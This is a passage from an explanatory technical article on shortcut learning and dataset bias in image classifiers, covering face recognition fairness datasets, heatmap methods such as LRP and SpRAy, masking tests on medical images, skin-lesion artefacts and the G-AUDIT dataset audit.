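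A training set with equal numbers of people from each group may not provide equal information about each group. Networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better than networks trained only on Asian faces did. One reason may be that the Asian and Indian training photographs contained many more close-ups than the test photographs. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that photographs within one group do not all contribute equally, and uses continuous labels instead of fixed groups to choose which people to keep in the training set. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) keeps the balanced set and changes the training method. A later section compares this approach with other corrections.

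It remains unclear whether balanced training sets would close the gaps that NIST found. Racial Faces in the Wild has only 6,000 pairs per group. Even if all of them showed different people, they would produce an average of only 0.2 false matches at NIST's usual overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. A direct test would be to train the same network on balanced and unbalanced sets, then measure false matches at one fixed threshold on millions of pairs.

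### Synthetic faces

Generated faces let developers choose the mix of groups in a training set without searching for more people. *SynthFaces* (2026) trained a network on a balanced set of generated faces and compared it with networks trained on other sets, including Vec2Face, which is also synthetic. On a balanced test, the SynthFaces network had an accuracy gap between groups of 0.043, compared with 0.068 for the next best network. The paper also used five standard tests to measure how unevenly the networks missed true matches across groups, as a ratio where 1 means equality. The ratio averaged 1.10 for SynthFaces and 1.53 for Vec2Face. The paper reports this as a 40 per cent reduction, but it is 28 per cent.

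The network trained on SynthFaces was also less accurate overall, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. If two groups have miss rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the ratio is 2. If a worse network raises both rates by 20 points, to 22 and 24 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.09, although both groups are worse off. The two sets also differ in how their makers generated the faces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. Synthetic faces do not fully avoid the problem of consent either, because face generators usually learn from photographs of real people.

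### Collecting faces with consent

Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes a set of more than 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and territories, collected with consent and fair pay. The people photographed described themselves, whereas BUPT-Balancedface assigns everyone to one of four groups, sometimes contrary to how they identify. According to Nature Asia, FHIBE's makers compared it with 27 existing sets and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent but was difficult and expensive to make.

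FHIBE is meant for testing fairness and robustness across people, cameras and surroundings such as lighting, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Recording all three could help testers tell whether a program fails on darker skin or on dim pictures. FHIBE has about five photographs per person and a thousandth as many people as the cleaned WebFace set, so it could not replace the large training sets.

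FHIBE is also too small for some tests. NIST reports one-to-one results for 50 groups, divided by region, age and sex. If FHIBE's participants were split evenly into 50 groups, each group would have about 40 people, which gives only 780 different pairs. Even with several photographs of each person, that is too few to reliably measure a false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

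## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: finding shortcuts in a trained model

FHIBE's records of lighting and camera let testers check for shortcuts that its makers anticipated. Shortcuts that nobody anticipated are harder to find, and a held-out test usually misses them. One approach is to work out which parts of a picture a trained model's answer depends on.

Researchers found a well-known shortcut this way in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs widely used to compare recognition models. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) studied two programs that recognise the set's 20 kinds of object, a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that measures small patterns of edges all over a picture, summarises how they differ from typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier.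 The table gives each program's average precision, which is 100 per cent if the program ranks every picture of the object above every picture without it. The last column comes from heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an answer.

| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | What the Fisher vector classifier mainly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture, with some help from the grass |
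| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | A copyright tag in the bottom left corner |
| Mean of all 20 | 60.0% | 72.1% | |

The two programs were almost equally good at recognizing horses, so their scores gave no reason to suspect either. In the example Bach and colleagues show, the network's heatmap covers the horse, while almost all the relevance in the other program's heatmap lies on the copyright tag.

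Four years later, much the same team returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). They report that about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets carried the tag, and that these pictures came from a single horse-themed website. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

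Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier can't have relied on the tag for most of them, although Lapuschkin and colleagues describe it as the classifier's main cue. Many of the untagged pictures show riding competitions, and in those the classifier used the hurdles.

Neural networks might still learn to rely on such tags, even though this one behaved better. It had already learned about animals from ImageNet, and it was fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one. The Fisher vector classifier also summarises several areas of the picture separately, so it can easily give extra weight to whatever usually appears along the bottom.

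### Computing a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance R, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, usually the input's value times the weight on the connection. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output score.

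Suppose a picture has only three parts (a tag, a horse and some grass), each with the value 1. Unit A computes 3 × tag + 1 × horse = 4, and unit B computes 1 × horse + 1 × grass = 2. The score for "horse" is 2A + B = 10.

1. A contributed 8 of the 10 points and B contributed 2.
2. A's 8 points divide 3 to 1, which gives 6 to the tag and 2 to the horse.
3. B's 2 points divide equally, which gives 1 to the horse and 1 to the grass.
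4. The tag therefore has a relevance of 6, the horse 3 and the grass 1.

Removing the tag from this picture lowers the score from 10 to 4, and this drop of 6 equals the tag's relevance. The two are equal only because the example uses simple addition. Units in a real network switch off below some threshold, so a part's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. The edited pictures are therefore stronger evidence about the tag than the heatmaps that led to them.

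The rule also assigns very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, its total is 0.1, so the inputs get 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues prevented this by adding a constant to the size of the total. The pixel scores then no longer add up to the output, but the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier improved. They judged a heatmap by replacing regions of the picture with random content, most relevant first, and measuring how quickly the classifier's score fell. It fell faster than when they replaced regions in a random order.

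To compare all 20 objects, they divided the average positive relevance of a pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognised largely by water and sky. It classified a shipwreck lying on land as an aeroplane. The ratio is only approximate, because the box around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky.

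### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

A person can study a few dozen heatmaps, but not every heatmap for a large collection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to cover a whole collection:

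1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. They used 20 by 20 cells, and sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it, and look for clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate from the pattern of links how many clusters there are, and pick out the classes where they are clearly separated.
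5. Have a person inspect those clusters alongside the original photographs.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and 0 elsewhere, and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate clusters. For example, if three heatmaps mark a tag and three mark a horse, with every pair linked inside each trio, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two clusters. Adding one link between the trios changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L to compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

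The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the horse photographs fell into four clusters. One marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the copyright tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The network's heatmaps for the same photographs formed a single cluster.

SpRAy put upright and wide pictures in separate clusters even though both clusters come from the same shortcut, which reveals a weakness in the method. It compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it groups them by where the relevance lies rather than by what is there. This works well for a tag that is always near the same corner. A shortcut based on grass, which might be anywhere in the frame, would probably be harder to pick out, and one based on a camera trace spread over the whole picture would be harder still.

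The 2026 reproducibility study tested SpRAy on images of handwritten digits in which half the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The heatmaps for zeros separated into two clusters, one for colour and one for shape. This confirms that the method works on an easy case that resembles the horse tag, in that the spurious feature appears in only part of one class. The study also notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explicitly say why they chose this kind of clustering over others.

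*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections. The adapted method uses the eigenvectors to draw a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, and people then search this map for unusual clusters. The clusters can also serve as group labels for correcting a model, as a later section explains.

### The padding around the aeroplanes

SpRAy's most impressive result concerns the neural network, which had seemed sound. A small cluster of the network's heatmaps for aeroplanes marked the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. This added smooth blue strips above and below a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight. Lapuschkin and colleagues had not noticed this pattern when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

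They checked the finding by padding the pictures in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most. Plain sky blue lowered it much less than a random plain colour did, and raised it slightly in two examples. In pictures of other things, smooth padding made the network's output more aeroplane-like than noise or mirrored padding did. The effect was larger in wide pictures, which are padded at the top and bottom, than in tall ones, which are padded at the sides.

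Most of the relevance in the network's aeroplane heatmaps lay on the aeroplanes themselves, which suggests that it didn't depend mainly on the padding. The researchers introduced this shortcut when they prepared the images, so nobody could have found it by looking through the original photographs.

Heatmaps can also suggest that a model isn't relying on a suspected shortcut. Both programs recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps marked the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles also tend to show horses from the front in mid-jump. A difference in accuracy between two groups of pictures can therefore come from something other than the feature that separates them. Editing out the hurdles, as the team did with the tag, would be a firmer check.

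### The wolf and the snow

In a well-known example of a shortcut, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow instead. People often describe the shortcut as an accident that heatmaps uncovered, and Lapuschkin and colleagues list it alongside the horse tag as another case of a model learning an artefact.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice a bad model if they saw explanations of its answers. They hand-picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on the output of a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

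They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with the influential regions marked and answered the same questions.

| | Before the explanations | After |
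|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, though some of the change may come from answering the same questions about the same pictures twice. A second group that looked again without explanations would have shown how large that effect was. Nearly half the students had thought of snow unaided, which suggests this shortcut was fairly easy to guess.

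The same paper describes an accidental shortcut in a text classifier. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out posts. It had learned from message headers and authors' names, and its accuracy on websites about the two subjects was only 57.3 per cent. A version trained after people had removed many of these words scored 88.6 per cent on the held-out posts and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Mechanical Turk workers who compared explanations of the two versions were good at picking the one that would do better on the websites, whereas choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the other.

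### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to recognise in a heatmap once it is marked. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They added chosen artefacts to training images, so that they could verify which models relied on them, and then assessed three types of explanation:

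- Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, as a heatmap does.
- Concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes.
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

None of the three was effective when the user did not already know about the artefact, especially if it was something hard to see, such as a blurred background. The second type seems particularly unsuited to the task because the user has to name a concept before testing for it.

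Feature attribution also wrongly suggested that some models relied on artefacts. This matters for the wolf experiment because every student saw a bad classifier, so losing trust was always the right response. Without a similar test on a good classifier, we can't tell whether the explanations helped the students recognise a bad classifier or would have made them trust any classifier less.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting shortcuts the user does not know about. It proposes a way to compare all types on this task. But ranking methods on models with planted shortcuts is easier than using one on a new model, where nobody knows whether a shortcut exists.

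The aeroplane padding fits the pessimistic finding, because people who knew the method well missed it in individual heatmaps. The pattern became visible once SpRAy had grouped similar heatmaps, which suggests a partial remedy. Grouping does not help with a blurred background, because the heatmap may mark the right area without showing that the model is responding to the blur.

### Hiding the object

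A masking test does not require interpreting a heatmap. The tester hides the object and measures how much of the model's accuracy remains. The tester has to know where the object is, but not what the shortcut might be.

The simplest version uses only a patch of background, as in the tests that identified people in Yale Faces B without using their faces. Erukude and colleagues report that Dhar and Shamir, who ran those tests, also tested Kvasir, a set of pictures from inside the digestive tract. A network trained on a 20-by-20-pixel corner of each picture was right 30.8 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. This doesn't show that a network trained on whole pictures would use the corners, and the test can't be done when the object fills the frame.

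Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran a fuller version of this test on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. They trained separate networks on five versions of the images: the whole X-ray, the X-ray with the lungs hidden, the X-ray with a box around the lungs hidden, only the lungs, and only the box. The box matters because hiding only the lungs leaves their outline visible, and because the box also covers the part of the heart that lies between the lungs.

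When the test images had the same masking as the training images, every network did well. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 across the five versions. The lowest AUC for any of the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia with the box hidden. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks therefore used information in what was left of the image beyond these three facts.

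The parts of the image left visible could still contain real signs of disease, such as fluid that extends past the outline of the lungs. To check this, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 masked and unmasked images. The images with the lungs or the box hidden included 35 cases of disease, and the resident found 2. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs were hidden. The check used one reader and a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the networks were using signs that doctors would recognise.

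The networks trained on whole X-rays also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. This suggests that they relied on shortcuts outside the lungs, though part of the difference may come from how unfamiliar the masked images were. An X-ray with the lungs hidden keeps most of its original pixels, while a pair of lungs on a black background looks quite unlike anything in the training set. The network's representations also differed more from those of the whole image when only the lungs were visible, with an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.90 when the lungs were hidden (1 means identical). Training a separate network for each kind of masking avoids this problem, but it shows only what a network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used.

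### A shortcut inside the object

Sourget and colleagues also ran tests on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the hollow in the disc (the cup) relative to the disc itself. The last column gives results from an external test on 18,000 whole photographs from another collection.

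| Training images | AUC on Chákṣu, same masking | AUC on whole external images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Disc hidden | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Box around the disc hidden | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On Chákṣu, the networks did best when the images showed only the optic disc and poorly when the disc was masked out, as one would hope. The results on external data are hard to compare, because the networks trained on masked images had to handle unmasked photographs as well as a new collection.

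A further experiment points to a shortcut, although the masking results suggest there is none. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0 for the network trained on discs alone. The network had evidently learned to associate a larger visible area with glaucoma, although disc size is not by itself a sign of the disease. Disc size also varies between populations, so such a network could do worse on people whose discs are unusually large or small.

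Heatmaps wouldn't reveal this fault either. The team used SHAP, which hides different combinations of image regions and calculates each region's contribution from the changes in the output. In the X-rays, it exposed some shortcuts that doctors could easily understand, such as pacemakers raising the score for an enlarged heart. In an eye photograph, it marked the disc, which is the right place to look, but could not show whether the network was measuring the cup or only the disc.

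The enlargement experiment also leaves some doubt, because a network can detect disc size much more easily when trained on cut-out discs than on whole photographs. Enlarging the disc and the cup together within whole photographs would leave their ratio unchanged, so any change in the network's answer would have to come from size.

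## Skin lesion images: checking the data before training

The tests in the previous section need a trained network. A team can also examine a training set before training, by checking which recorded facts about the images, such as the clinic or the year, correlate with the label. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed such a check on photographs of skin lesions, where several shortcuts were already known.

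Most of these photographs are dermoscopic, meaning they are taken through a lit magnifying lens held against the skin, often over a layer of gel. The usual task is to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions such as moles. Many public images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) describe it as more than 23,000 images from leading clinics around the world, taken with a variety of devices. They add that its mix of diagnoses does not match any real population. Melanomas are so much rarer than moles that a set in natural proportions would contain too few to learn from.

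### How rulers and ink came to go with cancer

*Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) explains that some dermatologists draw on the skin to mark a lesion's location, or lay a ruler beside it to show its size. If doctors mainly mark the lesions that worry them, ink correlates directly with melanoma.

Pooling clinics can also create a link. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a collection from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which used different cameras. Rulers were common at the cancer clinic, where staff use them to track the growth of tumours. Some invented numbers show the effect:

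| | Images | Melanomas | Images with a ruler | Melanomas with a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer clinic | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 300 |
| General clinic | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 2,000 | 600 | 700 | 310 |

Within each clinic, the presence of a ruler doesn't help predict melanoma. Half of the cancer clinic's images and a tenth of the general clinic's show melanoma, whether or not they include a ruler. But in the pooled set, 44 per cent of the images with a ruler show melanoma, compared with 22 per cent of those without. Image size can become a clue in the same way if each clinic's camera saves pictures at a different size, because the size then identifies the clinic.

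### Ink marks and scale bars

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

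| | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the ink almost certainly caused the extra false alarms. The Jerusalem Post, apparently referring to this study, reports 40 per cent more false positives, but the number more than tripled. Ink raised the melanoma scores, which pushed many moles over the network's fixed threshold. The AUC hardly shows the problem because most melanomas still scored higher than most moles.

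The network did better on cropped images than on even the unmarked ones. Something else around the lesions may have misled it, or it may have done better when the lesion filled more of the frame. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only the network's answers, not its training set.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) later studied the scale bars that some imaging systems add to pictures and found that four designs greatly increased the network's false alarms. With the worst design, it classified every benign lesion as melanoma.

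### Hiding the lesion

Bissoto and colleagues looked for shortcuts without deciding in advance which one to test for. They trained and tested networks on 2,594 ISIC images with more and more of the lesion hidden, much as Sourget and colleagues later did with chest X-rays. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the test after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUC for both tests.

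| What the network received | Original surroundings | Average surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Larger black box, about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the larger box in place, the networks still reached 0.711. Bissoto and colleagues compare this with the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists averaged on 100 images from the archive, but the comparison is not very informative because the two tests used different images and the dermatologists had not trained on this collection. Chance is a better reference, and networks given completely black images scored exactly 0.5.

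The last column shows that some of the remaining accuracy came from the boxes. With average surroundings and the lesion covered, a network could use only the box's size and position, yet it still reached 0.670 with the smaller box and 0.598 with the larger one. The larger box was meant to conceal the lesion's size, but very large lesions still got bigger boxes. Size is partly a core feature, since melanomas tend to be larger than moles. But Bissoto and colleagues point out that clinics follow no common rule for making sizes comparable between pictures.

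Surrounding skin may also contain real evidence. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* notes that sun damage and other pigmented spots nearby are hard to judge in a tightly framed picture. The experiment therefore shows that the networks could classify lesions without seeing them, but not that every cue they used was spurious.

To find the cause, Bissoto and colleagues inspected the images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Networks could detect each one easily, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.98, but each was only modestly correlated with malignancy. Weak clues can add up, and if seven unrelated clues each match the diagnosis in 55 per cent of images, a majority vote among them is right in 61 per cent. But Bissoto and colleagues thought the main causes were more likely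 to be things people can't see, such as small differences in equipment.

### Utility: what an attribute reveals about the label

As with the background in Waterbirds, an attribute is a likely shortcut only if it is associated with the label and a network can detect it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures these two conditions separately with a method called G-AUDIT. The figures below are from the preprint of the study, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026.

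They call the first quantity utility and measure it by mutual information:

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here A is the attribute and Y is the label. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known.

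In the example with two clinics, 30 per cent of the images show melanoma, so H(Y) is 0.881 bits. Knowing whether an image contains a ruler reduces this to 0.844, so the ruler has a utility of 0.037. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.734, a utility of 0.147. The clinic is the better predictor because the ruler predicts melanoma only through its association with the clinic.

Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result to correct for chance and for the number of categories, so an attribute that matches the label perfectly scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0.

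### Detectability: whether a network can read it from the image

To measure the second quantity, detectability, they train networks to predict the attribute from the image. They divide the images into several parts and predict the attribute in each part with a network trained on the others, so every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and the prediction, rescaled in the same way.

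This scale is stricter than accuracy. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, a network that correctly predicts a person's sex 74 per cent of the time has a detectability of only about 0.17.

However, a network may predict the attribute by recognising the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT. They randomly labelled some images as having an artefact, choosing malignant lesions more often, but left the images themselves unchanged. Networks still predicted these labels well above chance.

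Suppose no image contains an artefact, but 80 per cent of malignant lesions and 20 per cent of benign ones are labelled "artefact". A network that recognises malignancy can then predict the label with 80 per cent accuracy. Among malignant lesions alone, the same network always predicts "artefact", so it doesn't separate the labelled images from the rest. Pavlak and colleagues measured the information about the label within each diagnosis and found it indistinguishable from zero.

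For tasks like this, where the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT trains a separate network on the images with each label. The preprint then describes pooling the predictions before measuring the information, which could reintroduce some of the leak. In the example, the network for malignant lesions would always predict "artefact" and the one for benign lesions never would, so the pooled predictions would still look informative. But predictions that depend only on the diagnosis can't contain more information about an attribute than the diagnosis does. For the ISIC images, the diagnosis contains at most about 0.05.

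Measuring within each label can also create a false link when the input helps determine the label. Suppose the task is to predict deaths in intensive care, and that injuries and infections are unrelated but can both be fatal. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, so the two appear related. For such tasks, G-AUDIT measures across all patients together.

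### The audit of ISIC 2019

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a training set of 25,331 images, with each lesion labelled malignant or benign. They left out any image with a missing attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
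| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size have no medical connection with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. All three attributes may therefore reflect one problem. Every image had been resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so the networks could not measure the original size directly. They may have used traces of resizing, like those in the web collections, or the look of each clinic's pictures. The Jerusalem Post names the same three attributes in its August 2026 report on the study.

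Pavlak and colleagues had found a similar pattern in HAM10000, a set of 10,015 lesion images from two sites. The source of the image was the greatest concern, ahead of skin type, rulers and ink.

A utility of 0.05 may sound negligible. If half of the lesions were malignant and half of the images had some mark, it would mean that the mark matched the diagnosis in about 63 per cent of images instead of 50. To estimate how much harm such a link could do, Drenkow and colleagues inserted a mark of their own:

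1. They begin with a clearly visible mark, such as a watermark in a fixed place, that matches the diagnosis perfectly.
2. They reverse the mark in a random share of the images to lower its utility, and train a network to recognise malignancy at each level.
3. They test each network on images where the mark has the same link with the diagnosis as in training, and again on images where every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does.
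4. The difference in AUC between the two tests is the worst-case loss for that utility.

When the watermark's utility matched that of the year and image size, the loss was about 0.2. The loss is unlikely to be that large in practice, because a new clinic's camera would rarely reverse the link for every image and a watermark is easier to detect than a year. Drenkow and colleagues call the figure an approximate upper bound, but several weak attributes together could do more harm than a single watermark with the same utility as any one of them.

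Experiments in *Data AUDIT* give some support for ranking attributes this way. Pavlak and colleagues inserted artefacts of different kinds and strengths in 36 combinations, and their test correctly identified 32 as visible. The other four used very light JPEG compression, which made almost no difference to the networks trained on it. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses.

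### What the audit can miss

G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes. The ISIC 2019 audit did not include rulers or ink, artefacts already known to mislead networks, because they were not among them. The year and image size might indicate their presence if the clinics that used rulers also used particular cameras. Otherwise, someone has to annotate the images for these artefacts before G-AUDIT can test them.

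The scores also can't show whether it is legitimate for a model to use an attribute. Age has a utility of 0.035, but it is a real risk factor for melanoma, so a doctor would use it too. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and place on the body out of their ranking for this reason. For a less familiar disease, a specialist may need to decide which attributes are legitimate.

A detectability score depends on the network used for the audit, so a low score does not rule out that another network could detect the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues also trained a larger network to recognise malignancy, then fitted a linear classifier to its representation. This classifier identified the place on the body with an F1 of 0.624, compared with 0.288 for the smaller network trained for that task. Scores for the other six attributes were also higher, though by smaller margins. *Data AUDIT* describes direct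 prediction as a strong upper bound on what a model can detect, and these figures contradict that.

### ShortKit-ML: auditing representations

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, begin with an encoder that someone has already trained. Their open-source program takes each image's representation E, its label Y and an attribute A, such as the patient's sex. It looks for information about the attribute that remains within each label:

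$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

This resembles G-AUDIT's detectability, but for one particular encoder. The condition doesn't include utility, so it can hold for an attribute unrelated to the diagnosis.

The program includes more than 20 detection methods and counts how many of them flag the attribute. Cajas and colleagues compared 13 of them on chest X-rays and faces, but not on skin lesions. The count can be too high, because three of the 13 flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. In one X-ray collection, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the encoder. Without those three, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did.

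Counting methods also gives weak and strong evidence the same weight. In the other X-ray collection, only 6 of the 13 methods flagged patients' sex, although a simple classifier could identify it almost perfectly from one encoder's output. That classifier's result is more useful evidence for a developer than the count. As with camera traces, information in a representation may not affect the model's answers, so a developer would still need a test like Winkler's to check whether it does.

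### Skin tone and coverage

Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the ISIC 2019 audit, which means that a patient's skin colour reveals almost nothing about whether a lesion in that set is malignant. Skin colour on its own is therefore a poor shortcut, but the set may still have too few images of dark skin.

Suppose a set has 9,900 lesions on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and 20 per cent of each are malignant. The utility of skin colour is zero because the malignancy rate is the same in both groups. It would also be zero with 5,000 of each at that rate, or with no dark skin at all, because an attribute that never varies can't help predict the label. But a model trained on the first set has only 20 malignant lesions on dark skin to learn from, and missing all of them would lower its overall detection rate by at most one percentage point.

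The detectability of 0.424 shows that networks can partly distinguish skin colours, but it does not measure how well they recognise cancer on each. Leaving out images with missing attributes could also hide a gap in coverage. For example, if the clinics with the most dark-skinned patients rarely recorded skin colour, the audit would exclude most of their images.

Narrow coverage also limits what a test can show, as with Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* used a separate collection, in which the melanomas were mainly from people with fair skin (types 1 to 3 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale). Few of the melanomas were on the face, palms or soles.

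A table of skin type against diagnosis would reveal a shortage that utility misses. Developers also need enough cancers of each skin type in the test set, because estimates from small samples are imprecise. Winkler's network correctly identified 22 of 23 unmarked melanomas, or 95.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 99 per cent. If a random fifth of the invented set above were held out for testing, it would contain only about four malignant lesions on dark skin.

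## Hospital scans: testing on data from other hospitals

The look of a scan can be linked to the diagnosis through the hospital and scanner it came from, just as the look of a skin image can be through the clinic and camera. The audit of ISIC 2019 could only estimate how much harm such a link might do, because all the images came from one collection. A more direct check is to train a network on scans from some hospitals and test it on scans from another, where the link may not hold.

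### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks for reading X-rays work on data from other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, and knew of no earlier study that had tested this.

| | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Mean age of patients |
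|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 47 |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63 |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 50 |

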